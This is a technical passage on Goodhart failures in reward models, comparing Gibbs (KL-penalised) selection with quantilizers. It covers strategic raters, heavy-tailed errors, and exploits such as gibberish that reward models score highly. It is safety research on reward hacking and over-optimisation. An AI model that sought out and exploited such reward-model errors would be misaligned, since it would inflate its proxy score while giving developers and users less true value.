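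If the only errors come from k corrupt raters, the proxy score is wrong by at most k/n everywhere. Plain maximisation then loses at most 2k/n of true value, which is 0.02 for ten raters in 1,000, so Gibbs selection is not needed to keep the loss small. But under maximisation, a single rater can decide a near-tie, and one with a personal interest in the result might well lie to do so. Gibbs selection weakens that incentive, just as it does for bidders in an auction. Roth bounds the gain from lying by ε, so with 1,000 raters and λ = 100, a rater whose utility lies between 0 and 1 can gain at most 0.2.

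This property, approximate truthfulness, is weaker than it sounds, because if nobody can affect the outcome much, lying can neither help nor hurt the liar much. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that every strategy is approximately optimal under the exponential mechanism, and that misreporting can even be the better strategy. As a remedy, they usually let the exponential mechanism decide, but with a small probability they use a second mechanism whose only purpose is to penalise lying.

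Their example is a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes. A candidate might falsely rank her second choice last to help her first choice win. Under the lottery, the government occasionally picks two programmes at random and assigns each candidate to whichever of the two she ranked higher. If her first choice is not among them, the candidate who lied ends up in the programme she likes least. With enough participants, that risk outweighs the tiny gain from lying in the main mechanism.

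Roth uses a similar idea for auctions. The mechanism picks the price, and each bidder then buys only if their own bid is at least that high. Bidders therefore have a reason not to understate their value, since they may miss a purchase they wanted. Huang and Kannan show that when the goal is total welfare, suitable payments make the exponential mechanism fully truthful while keeping it private. These remedies all depend on participants having something to lose. Someone paid to rate chatbot answers usually has no such stake in the outcome, so the developer would have to find another way to discourage false ratings.

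The cap of 1/n also depends on how the developer turns ratings into scores. Reward models learn from comparisons and generalise to answers that nobody rated, so one person's influence need not be small. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, and the learned reward then trains the policy to follow that feature. The paper's own method fits a reward for each rater and takes the median of the fitted weights, which limits how far one extreme rater can pull the result. However, any method that removes every incentive to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare for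 k raters.

Zhang and colleagues get a more encouraging result by assuming that reward is a linear function of known features and that the comparisons cover all of them well. The privacy parameter ε for a single comparison is then proportional to λ times the number of features, divided by the number of comparisons. With 100 features, 100,000 comparisons, λ = 10, a reward weight vector of length at most 1 and their coverage constant set to 1, their formula gives ε = 0.17, so changing one comparison can change any answer's probability by at most 18%. However, this limits the influence of one comparison, not one person. A rater who supplies a thousand comparisons could have an ε of 170, which is too large to be a useful limit. The guarantee also covers only one draw, and the privacy loss accumulates over many.

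### Random noise in the scores

Gibbs selection has its best case when the errors are fresh random noise. Suppose each option's error X(y) is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance s². This is the regressional kind of Goodhart failure, in which the score of the chosen option tends to exaggerate its true value. Let B be the average exaggeration, where the average is over both the noise and the random draw:

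B = E[Σ G(y)X(y)].

Stein's lemma says that for a Gaussian variable X with mean zero and variance s², and any smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast, E[X·f(X)] = s²·E[f′(X)]. To apply it, hold the other scores fixed and treat G(y) as a function of X(y). Its derivative is λG(y)(1 − G(y)). Summing over the options gives

B = λs²·(1 − E[Σ G(y)²]) ≤ λs².

The number of options does not appear in the bound. The sum Σ G(y)² is the probability that two draws with the same scores give the same option, so B is very close to λs² when selection is spread over many options. The multivariate form of Stein's lemma gives the same bound when the Gaussian errors of different options are correlated.

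With plain maximisation, the exaggeration grows with the number of options. If N options all have the same true value, the top score exceeds it by up to s√(2 ln N) on average. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, note that the actual exaggeration approaches this figure as N grows. If every answer has a true value of 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.99 with a million answers and about 1.1 with a billion. Gibbs selection at λ = 10 picks an answer whose score averages at most 0.60 in both cases. At λ = 100 the bound is no longer useful, because it allows an exaggeration of 1, which is more than maximisation produces.

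Lowering λ makes the chosen option's score more trustworthy, but when noise is independent of true value, it doesn't improve the option and may well worsen it. Russo and Zou's simulations show this trade-off. They hid 1,000 real signals among 100,000 quantities that were pure noise with variance 1, then selected 100 items either by highest score or by Gibbs selection with λ = 2. Both methods did badly when the real signals were weak. When the signals were strong, both methods picked almost only real ones, and Gibbs selection exaggerated their size much less. At intermediate strengths, Gibbs selection exaggerated substantially less but also picked fewer real signals.

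For noise that isn't Gaussian, two general results together give nearly the same bound. Russo and Zou measure how strongly the choice depends on the noise by the mutual information I, which is the number of nats that knowing one reveals about the other. They prove that

B ≤ s√(2I)

whenever the noise in each score has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s. For maximisation among N equally good options, I is ln N, which gives the s√(2 ln N) above.

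Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, supply an exact formula for Gibbs selection. In the notation used here it is

B = (I + L)/λ,

where L, the lautum information, is the KL divergence that defines I with its two arguments swapped. Since L is never negative, I is at most λB. Substituting this into Russo and Zou's inequality gives B ≤ s√(2λB), and so B ≤ 2λs². Dropping the Gaussian assumption therefore costs no more than a factor of two.

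All of these bounds are averages over possible draws of the noise. A reward model's mistakes are fixed once training ends, so they are random only in the sense that training on other ratings would have produced different ones.

### Choosing and judging with the same data

Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates best with weight loss. The correlation will usually be smaller when someone repeats the study. The problem gets worse when an analyst looks at the data several times and each look guides the next. In Kaggle's prediction contests, for example, entrants see their scores on a hidden test set and then submit improved models. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) reports that scores on a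 second, unused test set often show that entrants had fitted their models to the first one.

Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy prevents much of this. Their basic argument applies directly to raters. If the developer had recruited someone else in place of one rater in the sample, the probability of each possible choice would have changed by a factor of at most e^ε. The original rater would then have been an outsider whose opinions played no part in the choice. So a sampled rater's average rating of the chosen answer is at most e^ε times an outsider's. Because ratings can't exceed 1, the average gap between the sample's rating and that of the whole population of potential raters is at most e^ε − 1.

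For 1,000 raters and λ = 100, ε is 0.2 and the gap is at most 0.22. The bound 2λs² is tighter. An average of n ratings between 0 and 1 has s² of at most 1/(4n), so the gap is at most λ/(2n), or 0.05. But the privacy argument also covers any later analysis of the mechanism's output, and it extends to chains of analyses in which each step depends on the last. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) explains that ordinary stability is not enough for such chains, because the analyst's decisions between steps can make the whole process unstable even when each step is stable. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits changes in the distribution of outputs, and that limit still holds whatever the analyst does with the outputs.

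Dwork and colleagues mainly contributed a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average. To keep the gap below 0.1 with 99% probability, their theorem requires about 7,200 raters and ε of at most 0.05, which allows λ up to 180. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) later gave a simpler and sharper proof, and showed that weaker forms of stability, such as a limit on KL divergence, give correspondingly weaker guarantees.

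For a single choice, this gives Gibbs selection a real advantage when the options are all possible texts, but very little when they are a list of candidates. With 7,200 raters and a million answers, standard statistics already guarantee with 99% probability that every answer's average rating is within 0.04 of the population's, so picking the highest-rated answer would be safe from sampling error. For a tolerance of 0.1, the standard argument fails only beyond about 10^60 options. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more strings than that at a length of just thirteen tokens.

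### Errors that all raters share

The results on noise and on reused data compare the sample of raters with the population it came from. Write m(y) for the average rating that the whole population would give option y. The error then splits into two parts:

X(y) = (U(y) − m(y)) + (m(y) − V(y)).

The first part is random error, which arises because the developer asked some raters and not others. The second is systematic error, which remains however many raters the developer asks. The bounds e^ε − 1, λs² and 2λs² apply only to the random error. For example, if most people are convinced by a confident answer with invented references, m is too high for that answer. Gibbs selection then increases the answer's probability, just as it would for a good answer with the same average rating.

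Hiring more raters can even make matters worse. Suppose every rater in the million-answer example is fooled by the exploit and rates it 1, but rates every other answer 0.8. A developer who wants ε = 0.2 sets λ = 0.1n. With 100 raters, λ is 10 and the system picks the exploit 7 times in a million. With 1,000 raters, λ is 100 and it picks the exploit 99.8% of the time. The privacy guarantee is the same in both cases, and neither has any sampling error, because the raters all agree. The larger sample lets the developer select harder on a score that every rater got wrong.

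A developer can reduce this kind of error only with information that the ratings don't contain, for instance by checking whether the references exist.

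## Which errors does the rule withstand, and which defeat it?

Gibbs selection guarantees a minimum level of true value if large errors are rare enough in ordinary output. How rare they must be depends on λ, because the guarantee involves the exponential moment E_P[exp(λX)], the average of exp(λX) under the base distribution.

### A floor on true value

For any distribution Q, the KL-penalised objective E_Q[U] − (1/λ)·KL(Q‖P) is at most (1/λ)·ln E_P[exp(λU)]. The proof works equally well with any other quantity in place of U, including one that nobody can observe. Putting in the error X gives

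E_Q[X] ≤ (1/λ)·KL(Q‖P) + (1/λ)·ln E_P[exp(λX)],

which is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Since V = U − X, it follows that

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − (1/λ)·KL(Q‖P) − (1/λ)·ln E_P[exp(λX)].

The first two terms on the right are the objective J(Q), and the last term does not depend on Q. Gibbs selection maximises J, so it has a higher floor than any other rule.

The floor is also the exact worst case. Suppose a designer knows only that the exponential moment is at most some number C. Whatever rule Q the designer chooses, the error might happen to be

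X(y) = (1/λ)·(ln(Q(y)/P(y)) + ln C),

which is largest for the options whose probability Q has raised most. (For options that Q never picks, any hugely negative error will do.) This error satisfies the condition and brings true value down to J(Q) − (1/λ)·ln C. Gibbs selection therefore has the best worst case of any rule, given this information. Its own worst case is an error that leaves every option with the same true value, and there no other rule would have done better.

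That is the best theoretical argument for Gibbs selection, but it is only as good as the bound on the exponential moment. In the three-type example, where one option in a thousand is an exploit with an error of 12, the floor is far below what the rule actually achieves:

| λ | Floor on E[V] | Actual E[V] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | −0.55 | 0.128 |
| 1 | −4.94 | 0.166 |
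| 2 | −8.28 | 0.110 |

At λ = 1, the exploits account for 99.4% of the exponential moment. A designer who estimated the moment from 500 ordinary outputs would have a 61% chance of seeing no exploit, in which case the estimate would be 1, the same as for a perfect score.

The floor is more useful when the error is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some σ, E_P[exp(tX)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Such an error averages zero under P, and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The bound on E_Q[X] holds with any positive t in place of λ, and t = √(2KL)/σ makes it tightest:

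E_Q[X] ≤ σ√(2·KL(Q‖P)).

Russo and Zou's bound for noisy scores has the same form, with mutual information in place of KL divergence. Suppose the proxy score is Gaussian under P with standard deviation 1, and the error is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.5. Gibbs selection at λ = 2 raises the average score by 2 and produces a distribution with a KL divergence of 2 nats from P. The average error is then at most 0.5 × √4 = 1, so true value rises by at least 1. This holds even if error and true value are dependent. If σ were larger than the standard deviation of the score, the bound would allow true value to fall.

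### One rare error of 10,000

Now suppose that ordinary options have a score and a true value of 0, while one option in a million is an exploit with an error of 10,000. Raising the exploit's probability to 1% costs

0.01·ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats,

and it adds 100 to the average proxy score. The standard deviation of the error under P is only 10. Anyone who mistook the error for a sub-Gaussian one with σ = 10 would have expected an average error of at most 4 at that distance from P.

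Under Gibbs selection, the odds of the exploit against everything else are about 0.000001·exp(10,000λ). They reach 1% at λ = 0.0009, pass 1 to 1 at λ = 0.0014 and reach 99 to 1 at λ = 0.0018. Keeping λ below 0.0009 would limit this risk, but the rule would then barely favour higher-scoring honest answers, since a one-point difference in score would change the odds between two of them by less than 0.1%.

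### Heavy tails

In that example Z is finite, so a small enough λ at least keeps the exploit rare. Kwa and colleagues define a distribution as heavy-tailed if exp(tx)·Pr(U > x) goes to infinity with x for every t > 0. But if the score is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every positive λ, so no Gibbs distribution exists. The KL-penalised objective also has no maximum, however large the penalty.

Their Theorem 1 shows why. Given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the mean and costs about

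(c/t)·ln(1/Pr(U > t)) nats.

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed for a fixed gain in the mean shrinks to zero as t rises. If Pr(U > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, giving scores above a million a total probability of one in ten thousand adds 150 to the mean and requires a divergence of about 0.003 nats. Giving scores above a billion a total probability of one in ten million also adds 150, but requires only 0.0000045 nats.

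For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence does not vanish. For light tails in general, a limit on KL divergence limits the mean, and the mean returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero (Theorem 2).

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A model generates text one token at a time, the choice of tokens is the only source of randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some way of choosing tokens. Together, the three theorems imply that if true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some trained models have an arbitrarily high proxy score, almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more true value than that model.

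Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although their theorems establish wasted optimisation rather than great harm. If bad outcomes are light-tailed too, a model at almost zero KL divergence can't be much worse than the one it started from. Such models are also only one family among those that score well. Which kind a developer gets depends on how training proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL divergence would both keep growing. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. Such training can raise the average score further by making exploits more extreme, but to stay at the target it must also make them less frequent or let the quality of answers fall. They argue that when the score is already high, letting quality fall allows a much larger gain in score than making exploits less frequent.

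The bounds for random noise in the scores also fail when the noise is heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that takes the highest of n noisy scores with probability 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. The mutual information between choice and noise stays near one nat however large n is. With Gaussian noise, that would keep the average error small. But if the noise exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), the highest of n draws is about (ln n)², so the average error grows like ln n.

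They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a KL penalty. To make the tails of the proxy scores heavier without changing the order of the answers, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The penalty had the same weight in every run, so raising the scores to a power also made selection stronger, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of stronger selection from that of heavier tails.

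### Errors that are independent of true value

No Gibbs distribution exists for a heavy-tailed score, but a system can still select by threshold, drawing only from options that score at least t. Theorems 5 and 6 of Kwa and colleagues cover this rule, as does most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work.

An option with true value v passes the threshold with probability Pr(X ≥ t − v). Near a high threshold, this probability grows with v roughly like exp(hv), where h is the rate at which ln Pr(X ≥ x) falls at x = t. A threshold therefore acts on true value much as Gibbs selection would at λ = h, and the tail of the error determines h:

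| Tail of the error | h at threshold t | Bounded true value as t rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with standard deviation σ | about t/σ², growing | approaches its maximum |
| Exponential with rate a | a, constant | levels off |
| Power law with density x^−β | (β − 1)/t, shrinking | ends at its unselected average |

In the last case, a stricter threshold selects less strongly for true value. Almost every option that passes does so because of an enormous error, and such errors are as common among bad options as among good ones.

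Theorem 6 extends the first row. If Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero and true value has no upper bound, average true value rises without limit. Theorem 5 extends the last row. If the error is subexponential and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, average true value returns to its unselected level. Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and it means that a large sum of two errors is almost always due to one of them.

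Theorem 4 is the earlier result that unbounded true value rises without limit under Gibbs selection when both it and the error are light-tailed. According to the paper's discussion, the proof relies on independence, but the theorem's statement omits it. Without independence, the result can fail. If V is Gaussian and X = −2V, then U = −V and selection lowers true value without limit. The tails must also be lighter than every exponential, because an error with an exponential tail of rate a counts as light-tailed, but Z is infinite once λ reaches a.

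El-Mhamdi and Hoang get similar results by tracking the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options. When true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond some threshold, a result they call the weak Goodhart's law. When error and true value are both Gaussian, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. Under the strong law, which applies when error follows a power law, the correlation turns negative, and average true value rises at first and then drops sharply. If true value also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide if true value has the heavier one.

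The power-law case gives a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.9, one can safely select about the top half of options, and if it is 0.99, the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

For log-normal error they have only numerical results, in which true value rises, falls and rises again. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Theorem 5 shows that any second rise must be temporary, because average true value eventually returns to its level without selection.

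If the error is independent of true value, a better option is always at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one, so average true value can't fall below its unselected level. The same is true of Gibbs selection, wherever it exists. In these cases, even the strong law means only that further selection loses what earlier selection gained.

### Errors that depend on true value

When error depends on true value, light tails no longer ensure improvement. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other options have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet average true value stays bounded as the threshold rises, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error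 in the band from −1 to 1 than from an equally high true value outside it. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favours the better options within the band. A narrower band around zero could bring the limit arbitrarily close to 0.

The example gets much worse if the noisy band is moved to between −3 and −2, which contains about 2% of ordinary output. Average true value under Gibbs selection then falls from 1.64 at λ = 2 to −1.92 at λ = 3, and approaches −2 as λ rises further. The error is sub-Gaussian with σ = 2, so the floor still holds, but it is too low to rule out such a fall.

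Heavy-tailed errors that depend on true value can do unlimited damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so the problem can't be detected from those two statistics. But the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse options. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the options that pass come from the levels with the heaviest tails, and average true value goes to minus infinity.

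Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this dependence further in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They call a case "strong" when true value falls to its minimum, a stricter definition than negative correlation. They also add a benign regime, in which the correlation between proxy and true value goes to zero among the top options but true value still approaches its maximum. Jointly Gaussian error and true value belong to this regime when true value has the larger variance.

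In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, true value is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and error tends to be larger where true value is lower. With the scale set to 1, the chance of an error above x is x^−(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. The average true value of options with errors above x is also x^−(b−1), so it falls to zero, the minimum, as x grows. They point out that it falls faster when the tail is lighter, which seems to contradict the other results. This happens because they compare tails at the same threshold, where a lighter tail lets fewer options through and so makes selection stronger. If the system instead selects the top thousandth of options, average true value is about 0.001 whatever the value of b.

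El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how easily a user becomes addicted to its content. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the designers' estimate of user satisfaction has a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. The setting with the highest estimate has an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best setting achieves 56,539. This toy model shows how a proxy that works well on average can fail badly for the settings it scores highest.

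### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly Gaussian except when Starling scored random tokens. Those scores included an outlier and may have a heavy tail, but chatbot text is closer to what a real base distribution produces.

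A sample of 30,000 texts would miss an exploit with a probability of one in a million 97% of the time, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its probability under the chatbot was about e^−1340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chatbot and would gain only about 0.019 in average score. (The paper gives 0.0257, which doesn't match its own inputs.) Gibbs selection would not favour this sequence until λ reached about 700. That is reassuring about one sequence, but the risk depends on the total probability of all the sequences that exploit Starling, and there may be an enormous number of them.

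More recent work also finds light tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small language model complete each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times. Scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 had an irregular distribution overall, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian. A tail may also look heavy because it mixes different kinds of text. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) studies a different score, based on how improbable a text is, and finds that its upper tail is a mixture of code, boilerplate and other unusual text, which no single tail shape fits well.

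An intensive search can find large errors in a reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at +33.64 or +43.78 on average, depending on the method, against +17.48 for good reference answers. Their search had no KL penalty, though, so it doesn't show that Gibbs selection at a moderate λ would produce such text.

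If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why true value fell in the 2022 experiments on over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are dependent. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) have since found a dependence that could explain the fall. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. Correct answers usually had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance.

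Yano and colleagues analyse best-of-n, but the consequence for Gibbs selection is easy to calculate. Suppose that a fraction p of answers are correct, and that scores are Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. The log odds of picking a correct answer are then

ln(p/(1 − p)) + λ(μ_c − μ_w) − λ²(σ_w² − σ_c²)/2.

The difference in means matters most at small λ, but the difference in variances dominates at large λ. With p = 0.3, a gap of 2 between the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, accuracy rises from 30% to 68% at λ = 1.6, then falls to 30% at λ = 3.2 and 5% at λ = 4. All the tails are Gaussian, so a test for heavy tails would not detect the problem.

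The error can also have a heavy tail when the proxy does not. Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed score as strong evidence of a light-tailed error, and consider it unusual for heavy tails in the error X and the true value V to cancel out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take that possibility more seriously. If some options are disastrous, true value has a long lower tail. The error then has a matching long upper tail even if the proxy has none, because an ordinary score for a disastrous option is a very large error.

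Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error in advance. They regard the strong Goodhart regime as a plausible default and conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation itself. They are right that the tail can't be known in advance, since the exponential moment depends on true values that the designer can't observe. Their claim about the default is weaker, because it rests on theorems about particular families of distributions and on the argument that human preferences leave many ways for a large error to arise.

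### Bounded and clipped scores

Real scores are bounded because a language model with a maximum length can write only finitely many texts. Developers can also clip scores at a chosen cap. No bounded score is strictly heavy-tailed, and Z is always finite. But a bounded error can still be very large, as the error of 10,000 was. Kwa and colleagues treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

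A tight bound on the error doesn't guarantee much on its own either. If score and true value both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1. Once its mean is subtracted, the error is therefore sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, so selection can raise the average error by at most √(2KL). That limit reaches 1, the whole range of true value, when the KL is half a nat.

Clipping fixes the problem of a single enormous score. If the developer clips all scores at 3 in the example with an error of 10,000, the exploit becomes more likely than all other outputs combined at λ = 4.6 instead of 0.0014, which leaves far more room for useful selection. The effect of raising λ further depends on which other outputs reach the cap. If no ordinary output does, the exploit still ends up with nearly all the probability. If 1% of ordinary outputs legitimately score 3 or more, they all tie with the exploit, and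 selection can't change their relative odds. The exploit's probability then never exceeds one in 10,000, however large λ becomes.

So a cap works best at a level that many honest answers reach. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models bounded scores in a way that helps to find such a level. For scores between 0 and 1, it models the probability of scoring within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ) when u is close to zero. If κ = 4, about a third of ordinary outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum, but if κ = 0.5, only one in 10,000 does. Many ordinary answers therefore score close to an exploit at the maximum in the first case, and very few do in the second.

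One drawback of clipping is that the system can no longer distinguish a good answer from a superb one if both are above the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards give the agent no incentive to seek gains beyond the upper limit or avoid losses beyond the lower one. Clipping from below is especially risky because it creates the most harmful kind of error. If true value is profit in dollars, scoring a million-dollar loss as −1 overstates its value by 999,999.

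The developer must also clip each score rather than the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average score and penalises KL divergence. When scores are heavy-tailed, producing a few extreme answers is still the way to reach a high average with the least KL divergence, so near-optimal models gain almost no true value.

A cap on the proxy also does not limit how bad an option can be. If the exploit in the clipped example has a true value of −10 million, a probability of one in 10,000 still contributes −1,000 to the expected true value. The protection in that example comes from the 1% of ordinary output that reaches the cap, which prevents selection from raising any option's probability by more than a factor of 100. As λ grows, clipped Gibbs selection approaches a draw from the base distribution restricted to that 1%, which is how a quantilizer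 selects.

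## Does a quantilizer give a stronger guarantee?

A quantilizer protects better than Gibbs selection against rare, enormous errors because it uses only the order of the scores, not their size. For the same reason, it gains less when an unusually high score correctly indicates an unusually good option.

### The rule and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed quantilizers in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score and draws from the base distribution restricted to its top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth of ordinary output. Every option above the cut-off becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every option below it gets probability zero. Options that tie at the cut-off share the remaining probability. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary output, and as q approaches zero it becomes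 plain maximisation.

No option's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q. So if c(y) is any hidden cost that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ P(y)c(y) = E_P[c]/q.

MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Taylor's work, gives the example of a trading system whose score leaves out the danger of a market crash. If ordinary trades do $1 of hidden damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most $10 on average. The proof doesn't involve the proxy score, so the bound holds even if the highest-scoring trades are the most damaging.

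The quantilizer's guarantee also holds for errors of any size. In the earlier case of one exploit in a million with an error of 10,000, the average error under P is 0.01, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average error of at most 0.1. Gibbs selection picks that exploit half the time at λ = 0.0014. With heavy-tailed scores, no Gibbs distribution exists, but a quantilizer still works.

One objection to any system that settles for "good enough" is that it might build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will seldom do this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under P. Demski and Garrabrant are less confident, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in the systems it builds. These views are compatible, because the guarantee limits how often the system builds a maximiser to at most 1/q times the rate under P, but doesn't limit what the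 maximiser then does.

### The best rule when only the average error is known

Suppose a designer knows that the proxy never underrates an option and that the average error under P is at most k, but has no idea which options the errors affect. Take any selection rule Q with density cap M. In the worst case, all the error falls on the option whose probability Q multiplies by M. The error there is k/P(y), which makes the average error under Q equal to kM. The rule can therefore guarantee a true value of

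E_Q[U] − kM

and no more. For a given M, the way to get the highest average score is to raise the best-scoring options by the full factor M until the probability runs out. That is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. So for any rule the designer might consider, some quantilizer guarantees at least as much.

The best q depends on k. Admitting more options raises the guarantee as long as they score above it, so at the best q the score at the cut-off equals the guaranteed true value. For example, if scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under P and k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1. The cut-off is then 0.9, and the selected options score 0.95 on average. Their average true value can be at most 0.05 lower, so the guarantee is 0.90, compared with 0.495 for ordinary output.

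A designer who sets q too low may not notice. In the same example, the guarantee falls to about 0.50 at q = 0.01 and to zero at q = 0.005, while the average proxy score keeps rising towards 1. Demski and Garrabrant object to quantilizers partly because lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. They also ask how anyone would estimate the average error or find a trustworthy base distribution.

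The previous section's results on score thresholds also apply to quantilizers. Maier and colleagues describe strong optimisation as keeping the top fraction α of options and letting α shrink, and this α is the quantilizer's q. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for how selective one can safely be is in effect a rule for choosing q.

A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring options, even though they are the options most likely to be exploits. When the designer knows only the average error, dropping them lowers the score without improving the worst case, since the error could just as well fall on the options that remain. But cutting off the top can be optimal if the proxy gets worse fast enough as options become more extreme, as a reply in the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out. In the three-type example, leaving out the top thousandth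 would remove every exploit, though only a designer who already knew where the exploits were could choose that cut-off with confidence.

### The density cap of Gibbs selection

Gibbs selection multiplies the probability of option y by exp(λU(y))/Z, so its density cap is

M = exp(λ·max U)/Z.

This is finite only if scores have an upper bound. If scores range from a to b, Z is at least exp(λa), so M is at most exp(λ(b − a)). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves similar bounds for bounded rewards the same way, by exponentiating the bound on reward and averaging under P.

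With a finite cap, Gibbs selection has the quantilizer's guarantee with M in place of 1/q. This can be far better than the floor based on the exponential moment of the error. In the three-type example at λ = 1, that floor was −4.94. The cap is 6.3 and the average error under P is 0.012, so selection can raise the average error to at most 0.075. Subtracting this from the average score of 0.241 guarantees a true value of 0.166, which is exactly what the rule achieves. Some of the quantilizer's reputation for safety therefore comes from the assumption that usually accompanies it, because an average error of 0.012 is more informative than a bound on E_P[exp(λX)] that one exploit in a thousand can dominate.

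The average is also easier to bound in practice, although a sample can still miss the exploits. If a developer checks 500 ordinary outputs, finds no errors and knows that the error is always between 0 and 12, they can be 95% confident that the average error is below about 0.072. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, this bound guarantees a true value of about 0.29.

The two rules can be compared directly when scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Gibbs selection then has a cap of λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), which is very close to λ once λ exceeds about 5, and an average score of about 1 − 1/λ. For any score distribution without ties at the cut-off, a quantilizer's KL divergence from P is ln(1/q), because every option it can pick has the same probability ratio.

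| Rule | Density cap | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| Gibbs selection, λ = 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Gibbs selection, λ = 27 | 27 | 2.3 | 0.96 |

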